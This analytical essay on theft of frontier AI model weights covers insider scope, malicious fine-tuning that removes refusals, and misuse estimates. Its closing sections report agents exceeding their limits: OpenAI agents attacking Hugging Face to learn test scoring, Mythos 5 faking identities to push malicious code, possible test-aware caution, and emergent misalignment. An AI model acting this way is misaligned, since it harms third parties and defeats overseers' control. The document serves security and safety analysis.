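| Staff and executives of cloud hosts | Disputed | A list of controls that hosts must have | Unknown |
| OC4 and OC5: states that target the company | No | No claim to stop them | Not stopped |

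An auditor with access to Anthropic's records might well mark OC3 as stopped. Anthropic says outside audits of its initial design produced important suggestions for improvement, but doesn't say what they were. Its security may also have changed since. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and reached version 3.3 in May. In its risk reports from that year, it set separate limits on which attackers it considered.

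Anthropic left out targeted state attacks because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those states' ability to do harm. That may be true, but it is a claim about uplift, so it doesn't change the marks in the table. If a later model does help states, the developer already knows that its security was not designed to stop them from stealing the weights.

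OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published an outside assessment that places them at any RAND level. Some developers have promised to keep out criminals and insiders, but such promises are the weakest grade of evidence. Based on the public record, an outsider should mark OC3 as unknown for all four and presume that attackers in that class and every class above it could have the weights. Any of the four may be better protected than Anthropic without having shown it. If a developer has published a model's weights, as Meta has done, every attacker can already download them.

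The security records of large technology companies give reason for caution about their data centres too. RAND names Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. It cites a 2010 press report that intruders at Google could have altered source code, and another report that the Lapsus$ group stole source code from Microsoft. Neither incident involved model weights, and both companies have had time to improve.

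### Insiders

RAND includes insiders in OC3, but they need their own rows. An engineer with access to the weights might steal them with almost no money, so a scale based largely on budgets and team size is a poor measure of the danger insiders pose. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

An outsider can also gain an insider's access by stealing an employee's password, infecting a laptop or threatening someone, all of which Anthropic lists as attack routes. Anthropic also describes a defence called two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. If this works well, it protects against both dishonest employees and hijacked accounts, because a thief who controls one account would still need to fool or recruit someone else.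 But if a trusted employee could defeat it, a criminal group with that employee's account might be able to as well.

Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised controls against insiders with no such access. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model needed the stronger protection.

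Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". It said ASL-3 had two main purposes, neither of which required protection from these insiders. The first was to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic thought this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a reliable way around the safeguards) than through theft. It thought the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk. The second purpose concerned models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, where Anthropic mainly worried that the AI might sabotage the company from within.

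The argument about weapons is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private. But if one employee published them, many people would have a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument about AI research has a larger gap. Anthropic's policy did not require ASL-4 security until a model could dramatically accelerate AI progress, so ASL-3 security might have to protect models that already did much of a researcher's work. A rival would have good reason to bribe someone for the weights of such a model.

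The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the earlier version of its standard, which public information doesn't answer. RAND designed SL3 partly to reduce the risk from employees, so a company could meet the revised ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

Six months later, Habryka published a post about people outside Anthropic. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that this must include teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that such a team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude if a senior executive approved. He believed a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, which would put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

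Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for cloud hosts. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky replied that version 2.2 had already put Habryka's scenario out of scope, and doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought stopping most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain that threat.

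Much of the dispute was about what "insider" meant. Karnofsky thought it could naturally include people at a cloud host who had authorised access to the weights. Habryka thought most readers would take it to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader meaning would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. He also said he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to *systems* that process weights, and that he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

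Clearer wording would settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, but not whether a host's executive could take the weights. Anthropic requires hosts to have controls such as access approval, audit logs and protection against insiders. Habryka replied that these controls can fail against people with physical control of the machines, and cited an Anthropic paper on measures that would make such theft much harder. Neither side published a test, so under presumed exposure the mark for host staff is "unknown".

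An attacker able to steal the weights may still be unlikely to try. Habryka, who did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year at about 6 per cent. If half of all attempts succeeded, the chance of theft in that year would be about 3 per cent. A critic in the same discussion put the chance that Microsoft had a team spying on its US customers at about zero, since a theft would be a crime and could permanently damage the company. A developer should use estimates like these to help decide whether a safeguard is worthwhile, but not as evidence that its security would hold.

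### Why the table goes out of date

Weights can be worth stealing for months or years after a developer finishes them, so a table has to cover later attacks. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly allowed for this. When testing whether a model was close to a dangerous level of ability, the company left some margin in case someone stole the model "in the months following testing" and improved it. It also planned to review and reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

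If a developer keeps a model at SL3 throughout 2026 and reaches SL4 in 2027, that model remains exposed to OC4, because a state may already have copied it. Each model therefore needs its own table, and the mark for each class of attacker should reflect the weakest security the model has had since it became worth stealing. A developer that plans to strengthen its security should do so before it trains the next model, and should delete old copies it no longer needs.

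Attackers also improve. RAND's scores describe what each class could do in 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes operations in which people used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

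Some of the attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one case, they went from one stolen developer token (a digital pass to an online service) to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

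AI changes what an attacker in each class can do with the same people, time and money. An individual with $10,000 is still OC2, but may now be able to run an operation that needed an OC3 team in 2024. A developer that tested its defences two years ago against the methods then typical of OC2 can't assume those defences would stop OC2 today. It should repeat the test with attackers who use current AI tools, or require evidence against OC3 before it marks OC2 as stopped.

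AI can also make a theft harder to detect. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, in which AI agents checked whether security products had flagged the attackers' malware and, if so, rewrote it until it escaped detection. A developer facing such an attacker should assume it is less likely to notice a theft than its past experience suggests.

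This evidence has limits. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they aren't typical, so they don't show how much the average attacker has improved. Perhaps only a few of the dozen possible zero-days work. None of the cyber cases Anthropic describes in detail involved stealing model weights, and an online service with one badly protected token may be a much easier target than a frontier developer. Defenders also use AI, and Anthropic uses Claude to help review changes to its code. On the other hand, the hackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Mythos and Fable models, but a thief who stole one of those might use it to steal the next model.

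### How a stolen copy reaches other attackers

An attacker that could never break into the developer's systems may get the weights from someone who did, through a sale, a leak, deliberate publication or a second theft. A complete table therefore records whether each class of attacker could get the weights directly from a holder and whether it could get them through another thief.

Criminals can be more likely to get a model from a state that stole it than to steal it themselves. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign state steals a model at launch, and a 5 per cent chance each year that the state's copy then reaches criminals. Over three years, the chance that criminals get the model this way is 0.30 × (1 − 0.95³), or about 4.3 per cent. If they also have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing it directly, that adds about 3 per cent, for a total of about 7 per cent. In the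 earlier example, testing and changing a model was worthwhile if the chance of theft was above 5 per cent, so a developer that considered only direct theft would wrongly skip the work.

How likely the weights are to spread depends on who steals them first. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals has reason to keep the weights to itself, but it may fail. RAND's examples of serious breaches include some at US intelligence agencies, and it cites a press report that WikiLeaks had obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. Criminals have more reason to pass a model on. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates put one victim's stolen data on a public website to pressure the victim into paying a ransom. If a group like that could steal the weights, a developer should assume that amateurs may soon have them too.

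The developer will usually have to mark the indirect route "unknown", because nobody outside the thief's organisation can measure the chance that stolen weights will spread. If it treated every unknown as full exposure, it would count itself as exposed to every class of attacker whenever one state could steal the weights, and security against criminals would appear to achieve nothing. Keeping the direct and indirect marks separate is more useful, because the developer can still reduce the chance of direct theft by criminals, and can use a range of probabilities for spread when deciding which safeguards are worth paying for.

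### Techniques can leak without the weights

A rival may not need the weights if it can learn the techniques the developer used to make them. These techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, define five security levels for them, and list 44 ways attackers could obtain them. The people they consulted rated human routes, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5.

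About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival that learned two years of these improvements could train an equivalent model with about an eighth of the computing power. It would still need chips, data and skilled staff, so a leak of these techniques mainly helps states and other AI companies.

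A developer should record the security of its techniques separately from that of its weights, because the levels can differ. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company aiming for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. They expect protection at levels 4 and 5 to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and think some of the measures may need government help.

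Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Stronger protection around the weights would not have stopped them, because they used Claude through those accounts. Distillation produces a separate model that imitates the original, so a developer shouldn't record it as a stolen copy. But if the imitation comes close to the original, stealing the weights adds less to what the rival can do.

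## Estimating the misuse possible with a stolen copy

Once a developer knows which attackers could have its weights, it must estimate how much harm each could do with a copy. Its ordinary safety tests are a poor guide if they measure the model as customers get it, because a thief can remove the model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about biological threats. It scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained away its refusals and gave it further training in biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

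A thief can also train the model further on a chosen subject, connect it to a web browser or hacking tools, and run it on the same problem hundreds of times. To estimate what a thief could do, a developer has to try all of this first. The developer takes the most capable version of the model that a thief could steal, removes the refusals, checks that they are gone, trains the model on relevant tasks and gives it good tools. The developer then compares the results with those of human experts and of models that anyone can already use. Wallace and colleagues call the training step malicious fine-tuning, and theirs appears to be the most detailed public example.

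### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few real attackers would have.

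Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero. This approach could preserve the model's scores on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training tasks came from published biology and chemistry question sets, in-house expert material and the data OpenAI had used to train its web-research tool. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

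For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable program to recover hidden text. The model had a command line with hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites containing the answers. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks that an attacker has to break into step by step.

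They compared the result with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below "High", the capability level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. The table combines their results with expert scores from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

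| Test | Expert score | Result for the maliciously fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above experts; about level with the three open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual | Between the two; one point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54%; median expert 42% | Below both; below o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
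| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below experts and o3; clearly above the open models |
| Professional hacking challenges | Not measured | Three points below o3 |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Not measured | 0%, the same as o3 |

The one-point lead over o3 is fragile. The model card, which reports results for a slightly later version of gpt-oss, puts o3 first on that test too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped run four more biology tests. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

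Malicious fine-tuning improved the biology results substantially but barely changed the hacking results. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tasks and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its attempts. The fine-tuned model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Other methods, including further training on successful solutions, added no more than four percentage points.

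An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. That may be practical for a well-funded attacker searching source code on its own machines, but on a live network, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

### How far to trust the result

Even this test may have underestimated what an attacker could do. The training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no real zero-days. The tools were basic compared with systems that divide an attack among several AI agents.

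The researchers also didn't restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data for gpt-oss, but they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, for signs that restoring it would help. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models did about equally well in biology, so an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data. This comparison is weak evidence about models whose developers removed a subject completely.

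Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but fine-tuned only gpt-oss. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats, beyond what they could manage without it. The 2025 paper says the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". Wallace and colleagues published a later version in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract says instead that the results led them to believe the release would do limited new harm.

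METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six, for instance by adding the training on faulty lab procedures. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or publish its criteria for High. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, but not how close either model came to High. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says this did not change its conclusions. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

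### Using the method on closed models

A developer can run the same test on a closed model, since it has the weights and usually better training software than a thief. OpenAI has done this at least once, when it maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini to develop the method before applying it to gpt-oss. METR received transcripts and preliminary results from the fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI was preparing for an open release, not trying to find out what someone could do with a stolen o4-mini.

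No developer appears to have published a full malicious fine-tuning study of a closed model to estimate the harm from theft. OpenAI has made versions of closed models, including ChatGPT agent, that don't refuse requests, but this covers only the first step and not the specialist training. Anthropic's allowance for a thief improving a stolen model, described earlier, was a safety margin rather than a measurement of how much a thief could improve it.

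The test is harder to interpret for a frontier model. Wallace and colleagues could compare gpt-oss with o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to use as a reference, so it has to compare its model with human experts, or run trials that measure how much further people get with the model than without it.

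The test's budget should also match the attacker's. Millions of dollars of computing would be a lot for most criminal groups but very little for an OC5 state, which could spend up to $1 billion on the theft alone. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the result. If a developer's security would not stop a state, the gpt-oss test gives a minimum for what that state could achieve, and the state may have classified data that no company can imitate.

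A maliciously fine-tuned model would also be more dangerous than the original if stolen. The developer should add it to the list of copies, protect it at least as well as the original and delete it after testing. The developer will need to repeat the fine-tuning and testing later, because a thief can apply new training methods to weights stolen earlier.

### Five factors for each attacker

How capable the copy can become is only part of the estimate. For each attacker and each kind of harm, a developer can multiply five factors:

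expected added harm = A × I × R × U × H

A is the probability that the attacker gets the weights. I is the probability that an attacker with the weights would try to cause this harm. R is the probability that the attacker could run and adapt the model. U is the uplift, measured here as how much the copy raises the attempt's chance of success. H is the size of the harm if the attempt succeeds.

The table of attackers from the previous step supplies A. Estimating I takes knowledge of the attackers, which may require a government's help.

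A weak attacker, such as an amateur, may lack the computing power to use a stolen copy. The gpt-oss-120b model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two terabytes of frontier weights would take at least 25 such chips to store, and running the model would take more memory. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that fine-tuning costs little compared with the original training, but that running the most capable models still takes specialised hardware.

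The best measure of uplift is a trial in which one group works with the model and a similar group works without it. A high test score alone doesn't establish uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models beat its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions by up to 60 per cent, but someone with those answers may still lack materials, equipment or practical skill. Wallace and colleagues measured how well the model answered questions and solved challenges, not whether it helped people with a real task.

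The following example uses invented figures for an attack that would cause $10 billion of harm.

| Attacker | Gets the weights (A) | Would try (I) | Can use the copy (R) | Added chance of success (U) | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | 30% | 1% | 100% | 2 points | $0.6 million |
| Criminal group | 7% | 5% | 50% | 10 points | $1.75 million |
| Small extremist group, with a private copy | 1% | 50% | 20% | 20 points | $2 million |
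| The same extremist group, if someone publishes the copy | 100% | 50% | 80% | 20 points | $800 million |

The last row applies only if the stolen copy is published, so the developer has to multiply its figure by the chance of publication. Even at 1 per cent, the row contributes $8 million, more than the other three combined. It also covers only one extremist group, while a published copy would be available to all such groups.

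If each of the five factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. A developer should therefore use ranges and check whether any plausible value would change its decision about a particular safeguard. The factors also affect one another. Greater uplift can increase I as well as U, because a group that believes the model will help it succeed is more likely to try.

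### Those who can steal a model often need it least

An intelligence service able to steal a frontier model may get little uplift from it, and has reasons not to cause an epidemic that could reach its own population. A small group that wants mass casualties might gain much more from the model, but would find it very hard to steal. In the first three rows of the example, a high value for one factor therefore comes with a low value for another, which keeps the expected harm small.

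Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that AI could make hacking so easy that weak attackers could steal weights too. Even then, Banerjee would worry more about states, because they would be more dangerous thieves. That is reasonable if each thief keeps its copy to itself, but it leaves open how much harm the copy could do after spreading to others.

The first thief may also do the technical work for later users. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so a novice with the original weights probably couldn't repeat the study. But someone more skilled could remove the model's refusals, add the biology training, compress the model to run on cheaper machines and then pass it on. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. A hosted version would also spare its users the cost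 of chips, which is why R in the example rises from 20 to 80 per cent after publication.

The estimate for attacks that novices could not otherwise carry out therefore depends heavily on the chance that a capable thief loses or shares its copy. A developer would miss this risk if it tested only for uplift to novices and then dismissed the result because novices can't breach its security. It would also miss the risk if it tested only for uplift to states and found that they hardly need the help.

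The mismatch is weaker for cybercrime. Criminal groups can be skilled enough to attempt a theft, have a financial motive to use the model, and still gain a lot from software that can attack hundreds of targets at once. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. For these attackers, the useful measure is how many operations they could run with the same staff. Testing whether the model can solve a single hard challenge doesn't show this.

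### How much a stolen copy adds to open models

An attacker who can download a similar model gains little by stealing one. The marginal risk of theft is therefore the harm an attacker could do with the stolen copy minus what they could do with the best alternative. Rescorla argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical, because they can already use open models that have no behavioural restrictions.

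The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index Epoch used, which combines results from many tests. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a four-month lag can still mean a noticeable difference in ability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. One of these simulations has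 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months on its own cyber index.

The shorter the lag between closed and open models, the shorter the advantage a stolen model gives its holder. Suppose open models reach the same ability four months after a closed model's release. A thief who takes the weights three months after release has a one-month advantage. With a seven-month lag and a theft three months *before* release, the advantage lasts ten months. Theft from internal systems before release can therefore add much more harm than the published lags suggest.

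The lag also limits the harm from secondary spread. In the earlier example, criminals had about a 4.3 per cent chance of getting a model within three years from a state that had stolen it. If an equally capable open model appears after four months, the stolen copy gives criminals something new only if it reaches them before then. The chance of that is about 0.5 per cent, or about 0.9 per cent with a seven-month lag. A developer may be justified in spending much less on preventing harm from the theft of a model that open competitors will soon match.

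### Why an average lag can mislead

Open models can entirely lack an ability without an average score showing it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) found in July 2026 that Kimi K3, then awaiting open-weight release, performed significantly below the latest frontier models. According to TechInformed, the testers gave it 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most cyber-capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The agencies tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards off, so the comparison is close to the choice between a stolen copy and a free download. The free download would be a poor substitute for an attacker who needs to break into Chrome.

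A developer also can't assume that the next lag will resemble the last. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The estimates also depend on the test set-up. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI use simple, standardised set-ups rather than the coding tools the models were trained to use. AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open models slightly. Its figures cover only cyber tasks, so they don't provide evidence about biology.

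A low marginal risk is also less reassuring when open models are dangerous. Suppose a group has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack unaided, 11 per cent with the best open model and 15 per cent with a stolen closed one. The theft adds only 4 points, but the group is now fifteen times as likely to succeed as it was without AI. Every developer could truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond what other models pose, while the total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem with open releases and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

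The remaining 4 percentage points can still mean great harm. If a successful attack would cause $10 billion in damage, they add $400 million in expected damage for each group that attempts one. An attacker might also be able to combine the models, using the free one for routine work and the stolen one for the steps that the free one can't do.

Open models are already capable enough for this to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. That is the most RAND budgets for an amateur attacker, though an amateur might lack the skill to set up the work as Epoch AI's researchers did.

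AISI points out that defenders with access to the best closed models can use the lag to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A theft at launch removes that time. Attackers with four months of early access could therefore do lasting damage by breaking into systems that defenders would have repaired by the fifth month. A developer should count that damage in full, even if the attackers could have downloaded an equally capable model soon afterwards.

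### What a state could do with a stolen copy

Novice uplift tests provide little evidence about the military, surveillance and research uses that would interest a state most. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic treats these uses separately from cyber and biological attacks. Its main concern is that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Anthropic says this concern doesn't depend on whether models have open weights, because a government could train one in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

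The five factors look different for surveillance. The state in the example had a 1 per cent chance of trying a mass-casualty attack, but an authoritarian state with a stolen model would almost certainly try to use it for surveillance. The harm may also be years of repression, which a developer can't sensibly estimate as if it were a single event.

Surveillance needs few abilities that a developer would think of as dangerous. A security service could use the model to transcribe calls, translate messages and connect records about the same person. Businesses pay for these abilities, and a model can have all of them while scoring poorly on every weapons test. To measure the uplift, a developer would have to estimate how many more people the service could watch with the same staff and chips. For military planning and intelligence analysis, the developer would similarly have to compare a team of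 specialists using the stolen model with the same team using the best model the state already has.

A developer can more easily measure how much a model speeds up AI research, because it can study its own staff. OpenAI rates a model High for AI self-improvement if, compared with how its researchers worked in 2024, the model helps each of them roughly as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant would. Wallace and colleagues did not try malicious fine-tuning in this area because they thought gpt-oss was far from High and a little more training was unlikely to help much. A developer whose models already do a large share of its research could not rely on that reasoning.

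A rival's gain from a stolen model depends on the tools it already has. Suppose a state's own model doubles the speed of its AI research, a stolen one would triple it, and the state needs six months to build an equally good model itself. With the stolen model, it would do the equivalent of 18 months of unaided research in those six months instead of 12. The extra six months of research would have taken three months with its own model, so the theft puts it about three months ahead. A state with no useful model of its own would gain more, but its gain should still be measured against what it could do with an open model, since it could download one.

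Anthropic says that large-scale distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of the US frontier. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, but Epoch AI and AISI found similar lags for open models, and most of the strongest open models are Chinese. If the Chinese government is already that close, stealing a released model would save it a few months at most, though stealing an unreleased one could save it more. In either case, a developer should base its estimate of misuse on the government's total computing power as well as on what one copy can do.

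## Estimating the risk that a stolen copy escapes human control

A thief who runs a stolen model becomes its operator and may be worse at controlling it than the developer was. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. If a stolen copy attacks a hospital on the thief's orders, that is misuse, but if the thief never mentioned the hospital and can't stop the attack, the thief has lost control.

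A developer should also separate the risk that a thief loses control of a stolen model from the risk of self-exfiltration, in which the model copies its own weights to machines outside the developer's control. The same defence sometimes helps against both theft and self-exfiltration. For example, blocking outbound traffic makes it harder for an intruder or the model to take the weights. But evidence that a model is unlikely to copy itself out is little help in predicting what will happen after a person has stolen it.

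### How models behaved under their own developers

A stolen copy starts with the same faults as the original, and several incidents in 2026 exposed some of them. During a hacking test, OpenAI agents (models that work through a task over many steps, using tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

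The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

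Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them.

Anthropic reported four more incidents, all in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two preliminary explanations. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

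None of this amounts to full loss of control. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert. It concluded that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and none tried to break out of the test environment. The rate for Mythos 5, about one run in five, comes from a difficult hacking exercise in which faulty instructions sometimes made the intended solution look impossible, so it is not a sound estimate for a copy that translates documents for an intelligence service. Faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, though, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

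UK AISI stresses that its test conditions differed from those of a public product because it had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. This difference is reassuring about ordinary customers, but much less so about thieves, because a stolen copy never has those filters and a criminal group would probably connect it to the internet and use it for hacking. AISI's exercise is therefore a closer guide to what could happen in that group's hands than the developer's experience with paying users.

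### What the thief cannot see or fix

The people who trained a model know what it usually does and have seen it go wrong. A thief can monitor the stolen copy but has to learn what to look for, and a few days of testing might not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were monitoring that use.

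Monitoring at this scale also takes a lot of work. When Anthropic searched its records for further incidents, it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged. Anthropic found none as serious as the four it already knew about. A state that kept good records could run a similar search, but a criminal group probably wouldn't try.

A stolen copy also misses later improvements. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic can move its customers to the newer model, but it can't make a thief replace a stolen copy of the older one.

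That improvement may be smaller than it looks. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the AISI incident in October, and both found that newer models misbehaved much less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developer intends) may have contributed. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved cautiously because they recognised that they were being tested. If they did, the improvement would give both Anthropic's customers and a thief who stole the newer model less protection than the 30 per cent figure implies.

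A thief can read everything that developers publish about incidents, including what went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, but not private material such as the full transcripts and the discussions between AISI and the developers. The thief also can't report a fault without revealing the theft, so if the copy starts behaving dangerously on a secret network, the developer and everyone else running the same model may never hear about it.

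### How further training can damage a copy

A thief will probably train the copy further, at least to remove its refusals, and the training may change behaviour that the thief never meant to touch. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to make quick money through violence. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment, and similar training on secure code did not produce it.

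About 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results, but only 6 per cent were misaligned on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points to this difference as a sign of selection effects.

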